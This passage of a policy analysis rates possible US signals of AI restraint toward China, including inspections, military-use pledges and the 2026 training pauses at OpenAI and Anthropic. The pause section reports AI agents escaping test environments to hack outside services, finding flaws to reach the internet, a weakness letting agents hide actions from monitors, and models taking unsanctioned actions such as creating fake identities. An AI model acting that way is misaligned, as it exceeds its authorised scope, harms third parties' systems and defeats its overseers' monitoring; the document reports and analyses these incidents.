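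The American seismologists who set up stations near Semipalatinsk in 1986 came from the rival country and took their recordings home, so Americans could examine the data themselves, even though the seismologists were not government inspectors. The closest equivalent would be a team of Chinese scientists at an American data centre, or a joint team approved by both governments. Domestic evaluators could still help prepare for such visits by working out how to protect secrets and interview staff, and by getting companies used to having outsiders on site.

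### How an offer of inspection rates

The ratings below compare two American offers. In the first, Washington invites Chinese inspectors to American data centres and asks for nothing in return. In the second, each country lets the other's inspectors choose sites from an agreed list. Both offers allow inspectors to count chips and check declared computing jobs.

| Feature | Unilateral invitation | Mutual inspection |
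|---|---|---|
| Cost | Partial: it puts secrets at risk, but the host can still train whatever it likes | Partial: the risk is similar, but the host also learns about its rival |
| Irreversibility | Weak: the host can withdraw the invitation at any time | Partial: leaving would be public and would cost the host its own access |
| Verifiability | Partial: inspectors could count chips now, but could not reliably tell what they were computing | Partial for the same reason, though free choice of sites would help |
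| Asymmetry | Strong: the United States leads and asks for nothing | Partial: the rights are equal, but the United States has far more to open |
| Consistency with domestic change | Partial: companies have begun to admit evaluators, but recently and by choice | Partial, for the same reason |

Offering to open training runs or data centres to inspection does not by itself limit AI. A country could open every data centre and still train the largest models in the world, and its rival would only have a more accurate idea of the danger. Inspection reassures a rival mainly when it accompanies a limit, such as a cap, that the rival could not otherwise check.

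The unilateral invitation may be both unsafe and unconvincing. A hostile rival could use it to steal American methods, so even a benign government might not dare to make it. A hostile government that chose which sites to open could show inspectors the harmless ones and keep its secret projects elsewhere. Letting the rival choose the sites would make the offer more convincing but put more secrets at risk.

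Mutual inspection is safer than one-sided inspection because each side loses its own access if it shuts the other out. However, China's acceptance would be weaker evidence of restraint than America's. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so China would see inside the leading developers while opening a much smaller industry of its own. A Chinese government with hostile aims might gladly accept that exchange. Its consent would be stronger evidence if inspectors only counted chips, because China would then learn little about American methods.

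## Forgoing military uses of AI

A government that will not cap its AI or open it to inspection can still promise not to use it for certain military purposes. The promise would leave its chips, data centres and models as they are. Public debate often runs together four promises of this kind, although they bind different people and would cost different amounts:

- keeping humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons
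- limiting autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval
- barring the armed forces from using a developer's models for certain work
- renouncing AI-based attacks on a rival's nuclear deterrent, the forces it keeps to retaliate after a nuclear strike

### Human control of nuclear launch

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In The White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

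The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still process the warning of an attack, recommend a response and pick the targets, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might have little else to rely on. Biden and Xi did not define human control or arrange any way to check it. They also called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but that wording does not rule out any specific use.

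The pledge required almost no concession from Washington, because the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar one in 2022. China's agreement was new. But few leaders, peaceful or aggressive, would want to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The main exception is a leader who expects to die in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union prepared for that with Perimeter, a partly automatic system that entered service in 1985. It would have let a small crew in a bunker launch the surviving missiles after losing contact with the leadership. The system kept people in the chain of command, but the Western public did not learn of it until the 1990s.

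Little further cooperation followed until the US and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI in May 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and no autonomous AI in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

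This understanding is broader than the one from 2024 because it also covers conventional war, but it is less exact. Bessent used both "any" and "major", and if only major actions count, a government could classify a drone strike as minor. He reaffirmed the Lima statement only by implication, since launching a nuclear weapon is plainly a major military action but his reported remarks on the agreement did not mention it.

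The Chinese wording was even more general. In the official account, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). He had used nearly the same words in September (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). A week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

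### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so one state can block a result. They gave a group of experts until a review conference in November 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by 2026. He was still calling for a ban that November, according to *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

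The United States has preferred voluntary rules. In 2023 it launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, under which states agree to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China had not. The first version also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but American officials removed that passage before other states endorsed the declaration.

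The declaration does not ban any weapon, and neither does the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, reissued in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That could mean that a person approves each target, or that a person chooses the area and time and then lets the weapon search for targets.

Beijing has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, Chinese diplomats listed five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, it works with no human involvement at all, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns to do more than its makers expected. Hardly any army would want a weapon it could not stop, so China would lose little by giving up such weapons.

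The two governments have since moved further from binding rules. In December 2023 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. In late 2025 the United States opposed a similar text. Neither country signed the declaration from a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026. In September Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to protect human responsibility and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress had passed neither before the Shenzhen meeting.

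### Usage limits at AI companies

AI companies can restrict military work through their terms of use, though several have loosened those terms. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google withdrew a promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. By that summer the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

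In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to include a right to "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they planned neither, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military carries out.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect the armed forces from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

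OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Its published limits resembled Anthropic's, but it accepted lawful use as the general standard. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, which would keep them off the weapons themselves.

Anthropic risked losing a large customer by refusing, so the refusal is good evidence of what Anthropic wanted, but it is poor evidence about the United States, whose government punished the company and had another supplier the same day. A Chinese military planner would also notice that the two limits covered little. Anthropic was already supplying AI for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Its main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models were too unreliable to control them, and better models would weaken that objection.

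### Attacks on a nuclear deterrent

A country can retaliate after a nuclear strike only if some of its weapons survive. China moves some of its missiles around on trucks, and the United States hides many of its own in submarines. AI that combined satellite images, intercepted signals and readings from ocean sensors could help a rival find them. It could also help hackers break the links that carry launch orders.

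Fear of such an attack could do damage on its own. A government that doubted its missiles would survive might build more of them, or plan to fire at the first warning, and its rival would then feel less safe too. Human control does not solve this, because a person could approve every step of the attack. Neither the Lima statement nor Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks included a promise to leave the other side's deterrent alone.

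India and Pakistan have made a roughly similar promise. In December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January they exchange lists of the sites. The agreement does not provide for inspections. It also covers fixed sites such as reactors, whereas listing the positions of mobile missiles would defeat the purpose of moving them.

### Why a use is harder to see than a machine

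Satellites could show a Soviet tank division leaving East Germany, but they cannot show what a data centre is being used for. The inspection methods that Baker and colleagues studied would not help much either, because they are meant for very large computing jobs, and running a trained model for a military purpose can take far fewer chips.

An armed force can adapt a general-purpose model for military work without making any change an outsider would notice. It copies the model onto a closed network, connects it to maps, messages and sensor feeds, and gives it instructions. It may also train the model further on secret data, which usually takes much less computing than the original training. A model that can find damaged crops in satellite images may need only modest changes to find missile launchers. The developer can watch for forbidden uses on its own servers, but it can see much less when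 the model runs on a customer's closed network.

Autonomy is no easier to observe. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can remove the need for approval. The presence of an operator also proves little, because someone who had to approve 1,200 targets in an eight-hour shift would have 24 seconds for each.

### How the four promises rate

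The ratings are for promises made by the United States, except for usage limits, which an American developer would promise. The United States would ask China to match only the nuclear launch pledge.

| Feature | Human control of nuclear launch | No autonomous weapons | A developer's usage limits | No AI attacks on a deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak: few leaders want to give up the decision | Partial: the weapons would help a defender as well as an attacker | Weak for the state, though the company may lose contracts | Strong if kept: a state planning a first strike would need these attacks |
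| Irreversibility | Weak: officials could change the system in secret | Weak: a software update could undo it | Weak: the company can rewrite its terms | Weak: the sensors, data and models remain |
| Verifiability | Weak: command systems are among a state's closest secrets | Weak: the difference is in the software | Weak: much of the work is classified | Weak: so are war plans |
| Asymmetry | Weak: both sides promise the same | Partial: the United States leads in AI, but China makes far more small drones | Partial: the company asks nothing of Chinese firms, but American competitors can replace it | Strong: the United States has more advanced means of finding hidden forces |
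| Consistency with domestic change | Partial: American policy has required it since 2022 | Weak: the Pentagon is expanding autonomous warfare | Weak: the government penalised the company that held out | Weak: Washington is also building a national missile defence |

A hostile state would give up a lot if it promised not to attack a deterrent and kept its word. But it could make the promise and secretly keep preparing the attack, so the promise gives little evidence of its intentions, despite the two strong ratings.

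A government's refusal to promise restraint can be more informative than its promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of benign governments and 85% of hostile ones would accept human control of nuclear launch. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a government is benign should become only about 53% confident if it accepts (0.95 divided by 1.80), but should drop to 25% if it refuses (0.05 divided by 0.20). China's acceptance in 2024 therefore removed a possible reason for alarm, but gave Washington little reason to trust Beijing more.

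### Making a promise costlier

A statute would be harder to reverse than a statement, because Congress would have to repeal it in public. In its defence policy act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders, but it attached no penalty. A 2023 bill would have denied money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. Cutting off money is stronger than a declaration because congressional committees oversee even the budgets of secret programmes, though a foreign government would still have to trust those committees.

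If the Pentagon published procurement rules that forbade certain uses of AI, foreign analysts could compare them with the contracts it announced, and employees could cite a specific rule when they reported a breach. Hegseth's order of January 2026 instead used contracts to remove the limits that suppliers had set.

A ban on connecting AI to particular systems could come closest to a limit on hardware. A government could keep the computers that transmit launch orders physically separate from any network that runs AI, so that reversing the policy would require installing new equipment. But no nuclear power would let a rival examine those computers. A ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check, because these vehicles need bases and tests and are large enough to count. Russia would have to give up Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone, to comply.

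### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return and offered the Soviet Union no inspections. The country lost little militarily, since it had nuclear weapons and many officials doubted that biological weapons would be useful in battle. The decision also served American interests, because other states might have copied a weapon much easier to make than a nuclear bomb.

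Nixon's promise to give up biological weapons went further than most AI pledges because the government also dismantled its ability to produce the weapons. By 1973 it had destroyed its stocks. It gave laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland to cancer researchers and turned the production plant in Arkansas over to the study of toxic chemicals. But the Central Intelligence Agency kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against the president's orders, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975.

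Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon was lying when he renounced biological weapons. Alibek changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the former American sites and found no weapons programme. Nixon's renunciation was real, but for 22 years it failed to reassure the scientists it most concerned, and they used their disbelief to justify their own secret work.

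### Norms and the dishonest

Supporters of unverified promises can point to what followed Nixon's decision. It helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and in 1990 a new US law made it a crime for Americans to develop or possess such weapons. The toxin became a scandal because the CIA had broken a rule its own government had announced. A public promise gives officers, lawyers and engineers grounds to object to a forbidden project, and gives other states grounds to condemn it. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has argued that a taboo on using nuclear weapons developed similarly after 1945, without a general treaty against their use.

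The opposing case is that promises without inspection constrain the governments that keep them and help others hide violations. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret programme. Declarations can also take the place of harder bargaining. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought, but they produced no plan for arms control talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the declaration but said that "we need much more than rhetoric".

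Which case is stronger depends on what an honest government loses if its rival cheats. In Kydd's game, every state that cooperates alone loses the same amount, but here the loss varies widely with what the state gives up. The United States could give up biological weapons while the Soviet Union kept them, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Human control of nuclear launch is similar, because if China secretly automated its launch decisions, the world would be more dangerous, but the United States would gain little by doing the same. An army that gave up autonomous weapons might lose battles to one that kept them, so its government would have good reason to keep the software ready.

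## The training pauses of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training and testing. Both did so for safety reasons, after their AI agents had got into other organisations' computers, rather than to reassure a foreign state. The pauses are still the nearest thing so far to a real trial of AI restraint, and a rival government can learn from them how much work a pause interrupts and how much of it outsiders can see.

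### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities. Those rules required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted.

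According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run. Smaller runs and evaluations continued, partly to test the new safeguards. Many jobs involving Astra stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

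OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some small experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By then the company had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level, and it planned to release the model soon, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitored. That use of computing continues after a pause ends, so over time it may be a larger sacrifice than two weeks without reinforcement learning.

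### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was doing a training task that should have limited it to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would not resume training that model. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, a much broader pause than the one in the summer.

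OpenAI ended this pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. The company counts 11 days from the incident, when it had stopped only the affected run. An Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), put the decision to halt other training on 25 September. If that is right, the full pause lasted about six days.

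OpenAI also kept some of its strongest models running to attack its own defences, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. These models found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

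OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A developer that shelves a release loses sales but can still study the model and use it internally. A foreign government worried about American capabilities would therefore gain less from a shelved release than customers would lose.

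### Anthropic's narrower halts

On 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were running without their usual safeguards in an outside company's tests, and a configuration error had given them internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

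Anthropic responded with three halts, which Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) lists:

- It stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models.
- It briefly stopped its own tests of unreleased models.
- For several weeks it stopped using the riskier environments, or practice settings, in reinforcement learning on unreleased models.

Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic disclosed the halts. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* found no end date for the pause in outside evaluations, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company was lifting it. Stopping the evaluations protected other people's computers but also reduced outside checks on models Anthropic was still developing.

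Anthropic had also kept about 150 product engineers on security, reliability and privacy work since early April. It said this work took priority over research where necessary. Moving that many engineers for months may have cost the company more than the pauses did, though Anthropic did not publish a figure for either.

Two weeks before it disclosed the halts, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The halt in riskier training was probably under way or over by then. Anthropic may have seen no contradiction, since it had stopped only part of its training, but outsiders relying on its statement would have had incomplete information.

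### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

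The original pledge was an example of tying hands, but Anthropic could rewrite the policy instead of breaking its word. It made the change publicly, so competitors at least knew about it. But the pledge had lasted less than three years, and Anthropic withdrew it before the incidents that put its safeguards in doubt.

A reasonable argument for the new condition is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may take the lead and the world may be no safer. The same fear holds back benign states in Kydd's game.

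The condition also means that Anthropic would pause only when it had the least to lose by pausing. A developer that is six months ahead and makes no progress during an 11-day pause loses about 6% of its lead. If it were only one month ahead, it would lose more than a third. A rival would learn more from a pause by a developer with the smaller lead, but the new policy does not require a developer in that position to pause.

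Anthropic stopped some training that summer even though it had withdrawn the pledge. The change made its behaviour harder to predict, because outsiders would now need to know how large Anthropic thought its lead was.

### Calls to pace the frontier

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, the Indian news agency ANI reported. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Later, in its assessment of the cyber incidents, Anthropic said it supported a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing.

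Rival developers responded to Amodei differently. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

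Musk gave up nothing by agreeing, and neither Altman's nor Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators limited the speed of training. A coordinated slowdown would also benefit the leading companies, because competitors would find it harder to catch up. A Chinese developer would therefore have reason to suspect the proposal, even if Amodei is sincere.

### Washington and Beijing

The White House did not order the pauses. An official told Axios in August that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the White House that Astra would be late. After the September pause began, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China, the Los Angeles Times reported.

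Days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Washington and agreed to talk more about AI. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

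The announced terms covered sharing information about AI dangers and coordinating on safety, but did not limit training or provide for inspections. An incident channel could still prevent one dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Beijing might not believe this, but a prompt explanation would probably be more credible than one given after China had discovered the intrusion itself.

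Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in his speech at the summit.

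The talks produced the understanding about human involvement in military decisions and Trump's promise of "joint guardrails", but no announced limit on training. KJZZ reported that Trump explained the guardrails by saying the technology "may be too super", and described them as a new move for a president who had resisted regulation. In the same briefing, Trump urged communities to accept more data centres and said he would stop American companies from building them abroad.

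Scott Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, thought they might start with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

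In public, Beijing talked mostly about access to AI and human control of it, and much less about what OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped. In July Xi had said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. China wants a larger share of the technology as well as protection from its dangers, and a pause in American training would not give it that share.

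### How the pauses rate

Outsiders learned about the main steps from the companies themselves, often after a delay.

| Step | When it happened | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | After the July attack | 18 August |
| OpenAI restarted its largest run | 28 August | 1 September |
| Anthropic paused riskier training environments | After the incidents it reported in July | 31 August |
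| OpenAI halted other frontier training | Between 20 and 25 September | 25 September |
| OpenAI resumed frontier training | 1 October | 23 October |

OpenAI waited 22 days to announce the October restart, twice as long as the pause itself. Until then, a foreign government that relied on the company's public statements would have thought the pause was still in force, and it could not have learned otherwise from satellites.

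The ratings treat the pauses as if a foreign government were judging them as signals, though the companies did not intend them that way.

| Feature | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Partial | The companies delayed valuable work, but much of their research continued |
| Irreversibility | Weak | They kept their chips, staff and methods, and could restart within days |
| Verifiability | Weak | Outsiders relied mainly on the companies' own accounts |
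| Asymmetry | Partial | The companies were among the leaders and asked for no matching pause, but gave up little of their lead |
| Consistency with domestic change | Partial for the companies, weak for the United States | Both companies called for slower progress, while the government rejected a slowdown |

The Soviet test moratorium was just as easy to reverse as the AI pauses, but it lasted almost nineteen months, and outside seismometers could detect most violations. The pauses were therefore a weaker signal than the moratorium, which Washington dismissed.

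### Willing sacrifice or necessary repairs

The most favourable reading is that the companies accepted a commercial loss they could have avoided. Both were preparing for expected stock market listings, and delays and admissions of lost control could worry investors. OpenAI abandoned the model involved in the September incident and shelved another that it could have sold. Dan Shipper, head of the media company Every, told Axios that researchers had become more worried as they learned how widespread the problem was. His account suggests that the concern was more than publicity.

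However, the companies were not entirely free to carry on. OpenAI's own framework required it to slow Astra, and lawmakers were pressing developers to control their agents. A company whose agents keep breaking into other people's systems also risks lawsuits and the loss of its own secrets. Some of the cost of the pauses may therefore have come from repairs that any competent developer would have made.

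Sceptics can also point out that the pauses were short and that the companies reported on themselves. METR and Redwood examined some of OpenAI's safeguards, but neither had confirmed the repairs when OpenAI announced that it had resumed training.

The favourable reading has considerable support on safety, because OpenAI stopped work twice when its controls failed and disclosed embarrassing details that it might have kept private. The sceptical reading is stronger on intentions towards China, because even a government that wanted to dominate its rivals would stop training an AI system it could not control, and would resume once it had fixed the problem.

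## Where the comparison with the Soviet case breaks down

The table lists the ratings of the AI measures. Each rating is for a step that the US government takes or proposes, except for the usage limits and the pauses, which depend on companies.

| Measure | Cost | Irreversibility | Verifiability | Asymmetry | Consistency with domestic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared cap on training runs | Partial | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
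| Cap on chips, surplus dismantled | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| Unilateral invitation to inspectors | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Mutual inspection | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| No autonomous weapons | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| A developer's usage limits | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak |
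| No AI attacks on a deterrent | Strong if kept | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Training pauses of 2026 | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial for the companies, weak for the United States |

No AI measure is strong on irreversibility or verifiability, whereas the INF Treaty and the troop cuts in Eastern Europe were both strong on verifiability. Better inspection technology could narrow that gap. Other differences from the Soviet case would remain, and some affect whether even a well-rated step would reassure anyone.

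### Stakes that grow

By 1988 American officials had a fair idea of what a hostile Soviet leadership could gain by deceiving them. It could gain a military advantage in Europe, which the Soviet economy was becoming less able to support. By contrast, a state that deceives its rivals about AI might later gain far more than it gives up now.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the extreme case, in which the United States alone develops AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage. They stress that such an advantage may be impossible, but a rival that feared one might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. They define restraint more narrowly than slowing down. The United States would keep its AI and try to convince its rivals that it would never use the AI to threaten their survival.

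One obstacle is the power-shift problem, which is that today's evidence may not apply once the balance of power changes. A government that respects its rivals while they can retaliate might behave differently when they cannot. Similarly, a financial penalty that looks huge today might be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer.

The type-shift problem is that a government's aims can change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. Bush faced a version of this problem in 1989, when he believed Gorbachev but doubted that Gorbachev would stay in power. Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival would tolerate. If the rival would lose 10 points by attacking first and 100 points if the United States used its advantage against it, the rival will hold back only while it thinks the chance of the United States turning aggressive is 10%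 or less.

In Kydd's game, a friendly first step can stop being informative when the stakes grow between rounds. The step is informative only if α, the weight of the first round relative to the second, is at least 2t, where t is the level of trust. When t is one third, that threshold is 2/3. If the two rounds have equal weight (α = 1), a hostile state defects at once and reveals itself. If the second-round payoffs triple, α falls to 1/3. A hostile state then gets 1.67 from faking friendship and 0.67 from defecting, so it copies the friendly step and its rival learns nothing from it.

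At the higher stakes, a first step can still be informative, but it has to be larger. A step twice as large would be informative again, and a benign state would accept one almost six times as large. But the sender has to guess how far the stakes will grow. If they grew tenfold, the first step would have to be nearly seven times as large, and no government knows what a lead in AI will be worth in five years. Yoder and Haynes cite several models, including their own, in which reassurance remains possible while power shifts between states, but that possibility is little help when the size of the shift is unknown.

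### Why expensive gestures fail

Patell and Guest argue that when a decisive advantage is at stake, a rival learns nothing from sunk costs. In their model, a state that is about to gain the advantage can accept a loss to send a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. The state would lose c in a war. If the rival holds back, an aggressive state gains V by exploiting its advantage, while a restrained state has nothing to gain from exploiting it.

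Suppose the rival attacks any state that does not make a sacrifice to signal restraint. A restrained state will give up as much as c, its loss from a war. An aggressive state will give up as much as V + c, because the sacrifice saves it from a war and also lets it collect the prize, worth V. If c is 10 and V is 50, their limits are 10 and 60, so an aggressive state would make any sacrifice that a restrained state would. Installment costs fail as signals for the same reason, because the state owes them whatever it does later.

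This reverses Kydd's result that a benign state is always more willing to cooperate than a hostile one. The models differ because a hostile state that cooperates in Kydd's game gives up an immediate chance to exploit its rival, whereas in Patell and Guest's model both types give up the same amount. Their result therefore counts most heavily against gestures such as large safety budgets.

If the United States dismantled chips it needed for its AI advantage, that advantage would be worth less. A rival still could not be sure of American aims, because an aggressive government might make the same cut to avoid a war, but the rival would have less to fear from those aims.

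A penalty for breaking a promise works similarly. If it is at least as large as V, even an aggressive state does better by keeping its word. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to America's reputation would be a large enough penalty. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other governments would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed their cooperation.

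### Escrow, locks and model specifications

Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that do not depend on anyone's disapproval. One is escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and the United States forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. In Quek's terms this is a reducible cost, since a state that keeps its word can use the assets or get them back. Their most practical candidate is a large stock of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American users could run the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy the chips after a violation.

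Escrow has three weaknesses:

- If the assets come back on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait for that date.
- A stake that is politically acceptable now may be too small to matter later. Patell and Guest even float the idea of depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more abundant.
- A country with overwhelming power might simply take the assets back, though it would have to strike the escrow and its rival at the same time.

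A "foreclosure guarantee" would go further by making the feared action difficult or impossible. American AI systems might lack the abilities needed for it, or reliably refuse to carry it out. The United States could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. Weapons that work only in certain places would be simpler, because they would need to determine only their own location, not who started a war.

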